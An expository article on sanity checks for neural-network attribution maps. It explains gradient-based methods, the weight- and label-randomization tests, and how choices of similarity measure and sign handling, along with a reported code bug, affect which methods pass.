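# Sanity checks for neural network attribution methods and their detection of spurious features

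## What attribution maps are and how two of them are compared

An attribution method gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its part in the model's output. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and the scores can be drawn as an image called an attribution map (also a saliency map or heat map). Engineers use these maps to debug image classifiers, doctors can use them to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and auditors hope to use them to find out whether a model has picked up an accidental pattern in its training data. Dozens of methods exist, and their maps of the same picture often differ, so researchers have begun to test the methods themselves. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) described the best-known tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized a network's weights or its training labels and checked whether the maps changed.

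### From pixels to a logit

An image classifier takes in an image's brightness values, three per pixel in a colour photograph, and uses layers of simple units to compute a score for each class, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. In most networks relevant here, this function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

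In a convolutional layer, each unit covers only a small patch of the image, and the same weights apply to every patch. The output is a stack of small images called feature maps, each showing where one pattern occurs in the picture. The last layers are often fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures until the right class usually gets the highest score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network of this kind, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images.

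The raw score for a class $c$ is its logit, $S_c(x)$, where $x$ stands for all the pixel values together. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Attribution methods usually start from the logit, because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of the other classes fall.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels lists the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ for each pixel value. Each derivative measures how fast the logit would change if that value alone increased slightly. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes all the derivatives in one pass from the output back to the input, applying the chain rule at each layer. At a ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the unit's sum was positive and becomes zero if it was negative.

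### Methods built on the gradient

For a linear classifier, with $S_c(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$, it is easy to rank the pixels: the larger the weight $w_i$, positive or negative, the more pixel $i$ can move the score. A deep network is far from linear, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. This is how Simonyan and colleagues arrived at the gradient map,

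$$M_i=\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

where for a colour picture they kept the largest of the three values at each pixel. Other researchers often keep the sign.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, $x_i\,\partial S_c/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model without a bias, since the terms $w_i x_i$ add up to the score. However, any pixel with a value of 0 also gets a score of 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background. If the software encodes black as 0, the map never highlights the ball, even if the classifier recognises it well.

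Both methods share a weakness, for which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input and one ReLU. Take $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat from $x=1$ onwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

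$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-ReLU example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over roughly 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. With a black baseline, the black ball again gets zero attribution, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero on its pixels.

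SmoothGrad deals with a different complaint. Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dust, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart. They therefore add random noise to the image many times over and average the resulting maps:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}M_c(x+g_j),\qquad g_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

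A noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well on their photographs, and adding samples beyond about 50 hardly changed the map. Some descriptions of the method differ on whether to keep the gradients' signs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) averages the absolute values, and notes that only the signed version is the true gradient of a smoothed model.

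Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the gradient at the last convolutional layer and never reaches the pixels. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of that layer and $Z$ the number of positions in it. The method first averages the gradient over each feature map to get a weight for it, then adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative results to zero:

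$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative values because those positions probably belong to another class in the picture. The resulting map is coarse, a 14 by 14 grid in the older networks VGG and AlexNet, and software then enlarges it to the size of the photograph. The map does depend on the class: in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. A method that gave nearly the same map for both would be class-insensitive.

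Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, need no gradient. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. SHAP averages each feature's contribution to the output over the different orders in which features could be added to the input.

Modified backpropagation methods use a rule other than the ordinary gradient to pass the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. This score is called relevance on its way back. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of such rules that divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. DeepLIFT, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are also modified backpropagation methods, and the methods differ mainly in how they treat units such as the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply a Grad-CAM map by a guided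 backpropagation map to get finer detail, and call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

The gradient depends only on the function that a network computes. A drawback of replacing it with a modified rule, as LRP and DeepLIFT do, is that the map can also depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP and DeepLIFT may produce different maps for two networks that have the same output for every possible input.

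### Why there is usually no correct map

Smilkov and colleagues said that no ground truth existed for evaluating attribution maps numerically, so they inspected maps of 200 photographs by eye. They judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients.

Part of the reason is that an attribution has as many unknowns as the input has features, but only one output to constrain them, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, completeness gives one equation for 50,176 unknown scores.

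A pixel's "part" in the output is also ambiguous until we specify what the picture is compared with. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients attributes half of the output to each input. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it attributes all of the output to the second input, because only that input differs from the baseline. Neither result is an error. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. We can't tell from that figure whether any of the six methods were wrong.

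A classifier may use an object's surroundings, so people can't judge a map just by whether it covers the object. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also marked the leaf under the insect, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought this may well be right, since context can contribute to a prediction. It is more worrying when a map leaves out surroundings that the model did use. Wang and colleagues consider a classifier that takes a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. A map that outlines the husky would satisfy most people but hide the cause of the mistake. An edge detector, which involves no neural network, would outline the husky too. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, a map's agreement with human expectation, from faithfulness, its agreement with what the model does. Only faithfulness helps someone find faults in the model, and it is much harder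 to measure.

One way to measure how much part of an image matters to a classifier is to cover it and see how the output changes. Covering a dog's face with a grey square will probably lower the logit for "dog" a good deal, while covering a patch of lawn should barely change it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used this method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. An occlusion test uses the same idea to grade an attribution map. The experimenter covers the regions that the map ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. A larger fall gives the map a better score.

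Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop only because a photograph with parts covered is unlike anything in the network's training data. They could not devise an empirical test that separated this effect from faults in the model or in the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. Some later researchers retrain the model on the covered photographs so that its training data includes such images. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and the retrained model is not the one that produced the map.

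Another approach is to plant a spurious feature in the data, which is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. For example, if nearly all the wolves in a training set stand in snow, a classifier that relies on snow will do well on those images but fail on a wolf in a meadow. An experimenter who plants the feature knows exactly which pixels it occupies and can draw a ground-truth mask, a map of where the attribution should lie. The mask is valid only if the model uses the planted feature, which takes a separate check. If the model does not use the feature, an attribution map that highlights it is a false alarm.

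Randomization tests compare two attribution maps for the same image, one from before and one from after a change to the network or its training labels that should affect the map. The tests don't require covering pixels or using a mask, but their results depend heavily on the similarity measure.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

Comparing maps by eye is unreliable, partly because their appearance depends so much on how the software draws them. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the rest, and that the map may come out almost black unless the software caps these values, for example at the 99th percentile. The software can also either keep the signs of the gradients or draw their absolute values. In pictures of handwritten digits, which are always white on black, a positive gradient is evidence for the class. In photographs the sign depends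 on the scene, since a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs.

Adebayo and colleagues scale each map to lie between −1 and 1 and report four numbers. Two of them are rank correlations. Spearman's rank correlation puts the $n$ pixels of each map in order of their scores and measures whether the orders agree. If no two pixels tie, and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of pixel $i$ in the two maps, then

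$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0.

A map of four pixels is enough to show what signs do to this measure. Let the first map be $(3,-2,1,0.5)$ and the second $(-3,2,-1,-0.5)$, the same numbers with every sign reversed. From highest to lowest, the pixels of the first map have the ranks 1, 4, 2, 3 and those of the second 4, 1, 3, 2. The squared differences are 9, 9, 1 and 1, which add up to 20, so $\rho=1-120/60=-1$. Now take absolute values. Both maps become $(3,2,1,0.5)$, and the rank correlation is +1. The two maps agree perfectly about which pixels matter and disagree about the direction in which every one of them pushes the logit. A researcher who reports only one of the two correlations can thus describe the same pair of maps as opposite or as identical. (Grad-CAM is a special case. Its final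 ReLU leaves no negative values, so the two versions coincide.)

Rank correlation takes no account of where the pixels lie. It also gives the faint pixels of an empty background as much say as the bright ones, since each has one rank. Structural similarity, or SSIM, works on small neighbourhoods instead. For a window of one map, $a$, and the same window of the other, $b$, it combines the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

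$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare average brightness, and the second factors compare the pattern of light and dark. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually $(0.01L)^2$ and $(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of possible values. The window, which was five pixels wide in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, slides across the picture. The score is the average over all positions, and it equals 1 for identical images.

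SSIM computed on signed maps, as it was in these experiments, can stay high even when every attribution has changed sign. If the four pixels above, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, form a single window, then the product of the two maps' means and their covariance are both negative. The two minus signs cancel, and the SSIM of these exactly opposite maps is about 0.98. If the window's mean had been zero, the brightness factor would have had no effect and the score would have been close to −1.

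The fourth number compares histograms of gradients (HOG). "Gradient" here means a change of brightness within the map, not a gradient of the network. The software divides each map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and measures the amount of edge running in each direction in each cell. The score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two maps' lists of these amounts. It is sensitive to outlines. In the usual version of the histogram, an edge counts the same whichever side of it is bright, so reversing all the signs in a map doesn't change the score.

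To find out what a low score looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero on average. Two noise masks also scored close to zero against each other, apart from a HOG correlation of 0.078 when the noise was uniform. But two maps of the same photograph may share its outlines even if they come from networks that have nothing in common, especially when the method multiplies by the input. Smilkov and colleagues note that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product where the gradient has none. Zero is therefore probably too low a baseline for judging a score of 0.5 between two such maps.

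## Replacing the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones

Engineers often draw an attribution map because they suspect a fault in a classifier. If the map for a photo of a wolf highlights the snow behind it, the classifier may be relying on snow, or the attribution method may have assigned high scores to the wrong pixels. People can't tell these cases apart by looking at the map, as Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations.

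The parameter randomization test introduces a known fault into a classifier by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. The weights hold what the network has learned, so replacing them makes the classifier useless. If the attribution map stays the same, it can't have contained any information about what the network had learned.

### The logic of the test

Adebayo and colleagues took the idea from randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with an artificially scrambled one. They compared a trained network with a copy that had some or all of its weights randomized.

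The simplest example is a linear model with two inputs and two weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Its gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so any change in the weights changes the gradient map. Suppose another method gave the same map for every choice of weights. Nobody could tell from that map whether the model uses only the first input, as it does with weights $(2,0)$, or only the second, as it does with $(0,2)$.

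Every attribution method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that don't affect its maps. Adebayo and colleagues reject a method only if one of its invariances is incompatible with the purpose of the map. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may still carry some information about the network's architecture (how its layers are arranged and connected). But it is useless for debugging, because the fault an engineer is looking for is in the weights.

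### Seventeen blocks and two small networks

The experiments on photographs used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google. A widely distributed pretrained copy had the right class among its five highest logits for 93.9 per cent of test images. Inception v3 consists of blocks that each contain filters of several sizes. Adebayo and colleagues randomized it in 17 steps, from the logits down to the first convolutional layer. At each step they replaced all of a block's filter weights, biases and the variables that rescale its outputs. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its tails cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

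They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. One was a convolutional network with 32 filters in its first layer and 64 in its second, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs. It classified 99.2 per cent of the test digits correctly. The other had only fully connected layers, of 2,500, 1,500 and 10 units, and reached 98.7 per cent.

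Cascading randomization starts at the output and randomizes one more layer or block at each step, until nothing the network learned is left. Independent randomization randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, so it shows which layers a map depends on. In the cascading version, by contrast, a map computed at the tenth step also reflects the randomization in the nine earlier steps.

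Some similarity between the maps of a trained and a random network is expected, because an untrained convolutional network still extracts useful information from a picture. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment on MNIST in which the features of an untrained network were enough for a test error of only 2 per cent. They conjectured that attribution maps depend mainly on the output of the early layers. The architecture strongly constrains what these layers compute, even when their weights are random.

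### The maps that changed and the maps that did not

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights and counted the gradient method and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. According to the paper, their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. The maps also barely changed under independent randomization, whichever layer was random.

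Guided backpropagation computes the ordinary gradient, except that it also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass. In Guided Grad-CAM, the coarse Grad-CAM factor can brighten or darken whole regions, but the fine lines come from guided backpropagation, so it is not surprising that the two methods failed together.

A medical example shows why this could matter. Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages in months from X-rays of their bones. They drew a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray, then drew another after replacing all the weights with random ones. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A doctor who looked at the first map would have seen plausible outlines of bones, and would have seen the same outlines if the network had learned nothing. (A later correction, discussed below, casts some doubt on this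 example.)

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed near the top of the range, as did those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps have large areas at or near zero. Where the maps from the trained and randomized networks are both almost zero, both factors of the SSIM formula are close to 1, regardless of the rest of the image. Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing. They judged each method by its similarity curves and by pictures of its maps, and for Grad-CAM the two gave conflicting evidence.

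### Why the bird stays visible

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depend on the similarity measure. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco (a small bird), the bird's shape is still recognizable in both methods' maps after several blocks of Inception v3 are random. The rank correlation of absolute values, the SSIM and the HOG correlation also stay high, but the signed rank correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are random.

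The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose the first pixel is bright and the second is dim, so $x=(10,1)$. Let the trained weights be $(0.5,-0.4)$ and the random ones $(-0.3,0.6)$.

| Method | Map with trained weights | Map with random weights | Larger absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.5, −0.4) | (−0.3, 0.6) | first pixel, then second |
| Gradient times input | (5, −0.4) | (−3, 0.6) | first pixel both times |

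Both signs flip in both rows. In the gradient map, the ranking of the two pixels also reverses. In the product, the first pixel stays more important because it is ten times as bright as the second, and the weights don't differ by enough to offset that. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same numbers as the product in this model. So the brightness of the image largely determines the size of the scores, and the weights determine their signs.

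Adebayo and colleagues checked this explanation without using a network. They multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors and compared the products. The structure of the image dominated both, especially when most of the image was empty. The problem probably affects other methods too, since DeepLIFT and one version of LRP are equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases when the baseline is zero.

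On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations of the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients follow the same curve. By that measure, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which had split results, are as sensitive to random weights as the gradient, which passed. They differ from the gradient only on the other measures, including SSIM, which can miss a reversal of signs even in signed maps.

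### The dispute over signs

The workshop paper had made a broader claim than *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, concluding that random and trained networks gave similar maps, both by eye and by rank correlation, its only similarity measure. It used 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes and 200 MNIST digits. Even for the plain gradient, the correlation fell at first but then held steady through most of the randomization.

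Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied to the workshop paper in June 2018. They argued that the attributions looked similar before and after the weights were randomized because of two choices in the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had taken absolute values and had included pixels whose attribution was zero by definition.

These were the black pixels, which always score zero when the baseline is black and which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST picture. After taking absolute values, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and all this agreement pushes the correlation up. If a share $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the scores of the remaining pixels are unrelated, then for a large image the expected rank correlation is approximately

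$$\rho\approx\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)^2}$$

when tied pixels share their average rank. With half the pixels black, this gives 0.86. With 80 per cent black, it gives 0.98, although the two maps have nothing in common beyond the black background. Sundararajan and Taly simulated the effect with random vectors and also found a correlation above 0.8 when half the entries were zero. The correlation of nearly 1 in the workshop paper's MNIST experiment is therefore no evidence that the maps of the strokes themselves stayed the same.

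Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the cascading test on 50 MNIST digits and a convolutional network. When they left out the black pixels but still took absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at around 0.4. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied images by random vectors, much as Adebayo and colleagues later did, and found an average correlation of 0.424 between the products (99 per cent confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). The brightness of the strokes alone would therefore produce about as much similarity as remained after randomization.

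Keeping the signs of the scores reduced the correlation to 0.0, even with the black pixels included. Zeros then rank near the middle, between the negative and positive scores, rather than at the bottom, so they add almost nothing to the correlation.

Sundararajan and Taly's reply also criticized how the maps were displayed. When they drew positive and negative scores in separate colour channels, parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as more layers became random. The trained network's map marked whole strokes, while the random networks' maps were broken up. They added that scaling every map to the same range hides the total attribution, which shrank towards zero during randomization. This last point doesn't help much, because by completeness the total is the difference between two logits, which can be read off the classifier without a map and doesn't show which pixels matter.

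Sundararajan and Taly's point about black pixels holds only for images like MNIST digits. Few pixels in an ordinary photograph are identical to the baseline, but the absolute-value correlation also stayed high for Integrated Gradients on ImageNet. Multiplication by the image must explain that result. Neither side disputes that this multiplication leaves a trace of the picture in a random network's map. Sundararajan and Taly treat the trace as a lower limit on the correlation, while Adebayo and colleagues treat it as a danger for anyone who judges the map by eye.

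Which view matters more depends on how people use the maps. Maps that keep the signs of the attributions contain information that depends on the weights. Taking absolute values, as Smilkov and colleagues recommended for photographs, discards much of that information and keeps the outline of the bird. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at pictures rather than numbers and that the pictures needed more work. They limited their claim to Integrated Gradients and MNIST, and said they had not shown attribution methods to be trustworthy.

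A signed rank correlation of zero is also rather weak evidence in a method's favour, because a program that copied the photograph and gave each pixel a random sign would score zero too. Averaging over many images can also mislead. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) observed that, for one LRP rule and a closely related method, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the entire map. They didn't want to count this as a real change, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and reported the higher SSIM. If the sign reversed in half of all cases, the signed correlations would be +1 and −1 equally often and average zero, even though the pattern in the map never changed.

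*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper, addressed the criticism by reporting the rank correlation both with and without signs and by adding maps in two colours. The plain gradient now passed the test, and the claim of insensitivity was narrowed mainly to guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

### An error in the code

Part of that narrower claim was also wrong. When Sixt and colleagues ran the test, their guided backpropagation maps differed from the published ones. They report in a footnote that they confirmed a bug in the original implementation. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomization reached the early layers.

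In a correction published alongside their code, Adebayo and colleagues report that guided backpropagation's map still does not change when the weights in the higher layers are random, but becomes distorted once the lower layers are random. They maintain that the paper's overall findings are unchanged, and note that the map from a completely random network still looks very much like the input image. The test, however, compares that map with the trained network's map, not with the input image.

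The result for the higher layers does not depend on the faulty code. Sixt and colleagues used different software and a different network, VGG-16, and found that the guided backpropagation map stayed identical when they randomized the last layer. This alone is a serious failure, because the last layer contains the weights that turn the same features into one logit for "gazelle" and another for "fireboat". A method whose output doesn't depend on those weights can't explain why the network chose one class over the other. Sixt and colleagues found the same failure in several other modified backpropagation methods, including common versions of LRP.

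The correction rules out the paper's strongest claim, that some methods are independent of the model. Guided backpropagation depends on the early layers, so its map may help a researcher who wants to know what the first filters respond to. The bone X-ray example is now uncertain too, because it compared a trained network with a completely random one. The bug had hidden a difference in that same comparison on Inception v3, and the correction doesn't mention the X-ray example.

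### What a pass and a fail mean

A map that fails the test is unsuitable for any use that depends on the randomized weights. Guided backpropagation maps, for example, can't explain a choice between classes, because they don't depend on the last layer. A map that fails may still have other uses, and Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

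The choice of images can also make a failure look worse than it is. MNIST digits sit on a blank background, so any network that responds to the image has to respond to the strokes. Two quite different networks may therefore have similar attribution maps that are both correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue more generally that the tasks in the 2018 experiments confounded the results, and that the experiments therefore don't fully establish that the failing methods are insensitive to the model.

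An attribution method must pass this test if its maps are supposed to help find faults in what a network has learned, but passing isn't sufficient. Sarpong and Commey took the same position on this test and the related one with shuffled training labels in their July 2026 taxonomy of attribution methods, writing that a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task at hand. For example, a program could use the network's weights as the seed of a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a map. Any change in the weights would produce a completely different map, so the program would pass even though its maps would be worthless.

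Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report at least one of the two randomization tests, together with separate measures of faithfulness and stability. But their table lists Integrated Gradients and gradient times input as passing without qualification, citing the 2018 paper, and does not separate the results for signed and absolute values. Readers can learn little about these two methods from a "pass" without knowing which similarity measure was used and how signs were treated.

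The test also compares a trained network with one that has lost some or all of its training, while an engineer usually faces a much smaller difference. A classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow may share most of its weights with one that recognizes them by their shape. A method's map can change greatly when random numbers replace every weight, yet be nearly the same for both of these classifiers.

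## Training on shuffled labels and comparing maps with an edge detector

A network with random weights has learned nothing. The second test of Adebayo and colleagues, called label randomization, instead uses a network that has been fully trained, but on the wrong labels. They shuffled the labels of all the training images, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 7 and the next 0. They trained a new network of the same architecture on these labels, then compared its attribution maps with those of the original network on the same test images.

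### A network that can only memorize

The idea of training on shuffled labels came from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can fit completely random labels. Shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over from one picture to the next, so the network has to memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95 per cent of the training images. On test images, the networks did no better than guessing, or about 10 per cent correct for ten classes.

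Suppose a network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its attribution maps look the same as those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, the maps cannot be used to explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with both of their small networks.

| Method | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
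| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Changes visibly, but most of the digit still has positive scores |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Many signs change, but the digit is still clearly visible |

The digit was most visible on MNIST, where background pixels are zero, but items of clothing also kept their shapes. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who judged such a map by eye could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

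Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, found the same thing with a larger network. They adapted AlexNet to greyscale images and trained it on shuffled MNIST labels to more than 98 per cent accuracy. A handwritten 3 was still visible in the gradient-times-input map.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced this to one step of the calculation. They drew Integrated Gradients maps on MNIST with and without the final multiplication by $x_i-x'_i$, the difference between the image and the baseline. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the maps with the multiplication still showed the digit, while those without it looked random. When they randomized the weights of an Inception network, leaving out the multiplication also roughly halved the SSIM between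 maps.

Whether a method passes depends partly on interpretation. Sarpong and Commey, citing the 2018 paper, list gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as passing the label test and guided backpropagation as failing it. But in that paper, all three kinds of map changed visibly and left the digit recognizable. They differ most clearly in their signs, so someone who looks only at absolute values has little reason to judge them differently.

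### What shuffled labels still teach

In the reviews published by NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee was not fully convinced by the label test, because the features that help a network classify an image could also help it memorize the image. If so, a good attribution method might give similar maps for the network trained on true labels and the one trained on shuffled labels.

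Later research supports part of this objection. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that, for normally distributed inputs, training on random labels aligns a network's first-layer weights with the principal components of the data, the main directions in which the inputs vary. In experiments on small photographs, they found approximately the same alignment with both random and real labels. Their explanation is that a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the whole picture's label. A network first trained on random labels could also learn a new set of images faster than an untrained one, although with other settings it learned more slowly.

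*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports a stronger effect when training includes altered copies of each image. The networks learned useful features in most layers and fitted the random labels only in the last ones. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) also acknowledges that memorizing networks may capture real properties of their inputs.

The two networks in the label test therefore probably have similar early layers. A method that depends mostly on those layers, such as guided backpropagation, will give similar maps for both networks without being wrong about them. The later layers differ much more because they connect the features to different labels. A map that hardly changes between the networks is therefore a poor explanation of why a network chose a class, but some similarity between the maps doesn't prove that the method is faulty.

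### Why multiplying by the image keeps its outline

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a photograph $x$ by two random vectors, $u$ and $v$, and found that the products $x_iu_i$ and $x_iv_i$ were similar even when the vectors differed drastically. They concluded that methods that multiply the input by the gradient could "conceivably mostly return the input" when gradients look noisy.

Logarithms show why. For any pixel that isn't zero,

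$$\log|x_iu_i|=\log|x_i|+\log|u_i|,\qquad \log|x_iv_i|=\log|x_i|+\log|v_i|$$

Both products contain the term $\log|x_i|$. If $u$ and $v$ are independent of each other and of the image and have the same distribution, the correlation between the two logarithms is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log|x|)+\mathrm{Var}(\log|u|)}$$

This gets closer to 1 as the brightness varies more across the picture. Multiplying the random numbers by ten doesn't change it, since that adds the same constant to every logarithm.

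Pixels with the value zero strengthen the effect. Take a row of ten pixels in which seven are black and three belong to a pen stroke:

| Brightness | $u$ | $v$ | Product with $u$ | Product with $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.45 | −0.63 |
| 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| 0 (seven pixels) | any | any | 0 | 0 |

With absolute values, the two products rank the three stroke pixels in opposite orders, so their rank correlation on those pixels is −1. But over all ten pixels it is +0.93, because both maps rank the stroke above the background. If we keep the signs, the rank correlation over all ten pixels is −0.34.

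A referee argued that the underlying problem was that these methods treat the value zero as special. This makes some sense on MNIST, where zero means no stroke, but in a photograph black is a colour like any other. If the software scales brightness from −1 to 1, mid-grey, rather than black, always scores zero, and the outline in the product changes.

Random vectors are a good model of the gradient in a random network, but a trained network's gradient is related to the image. Gupta and Arora prove this for ReLU networks without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies the logit by the same number, so $S_c(\lambda x)=\lambda S_c(x)$. Differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda=1$ gives

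$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}=S_c(x)$$

The gradient times input scores therefore add up to the logit, and a high logit requires the gradient to align somewhat with the image. Gupta and Arora measured an alignment of 0.1 to 0.2 for the chosen class, where 1 means the same direction. Two random vectors with 10,000 entries would have an alignment of about 0.01.

They used this to design a correction that compares the maps for all classes. A pixel keeps a positive score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels become zero. The correction removed the 3 from the shuffled-label map and left an almost blank map when they randomized any layer of a network trained on ImageNet. But the rule would blank out most of any random map. If the scores for ten classes are independent random numbers, only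 about a fifth of the pixels survive, so passing the test this way doesn't show that the pixels left in a trained network's map are the right ones.

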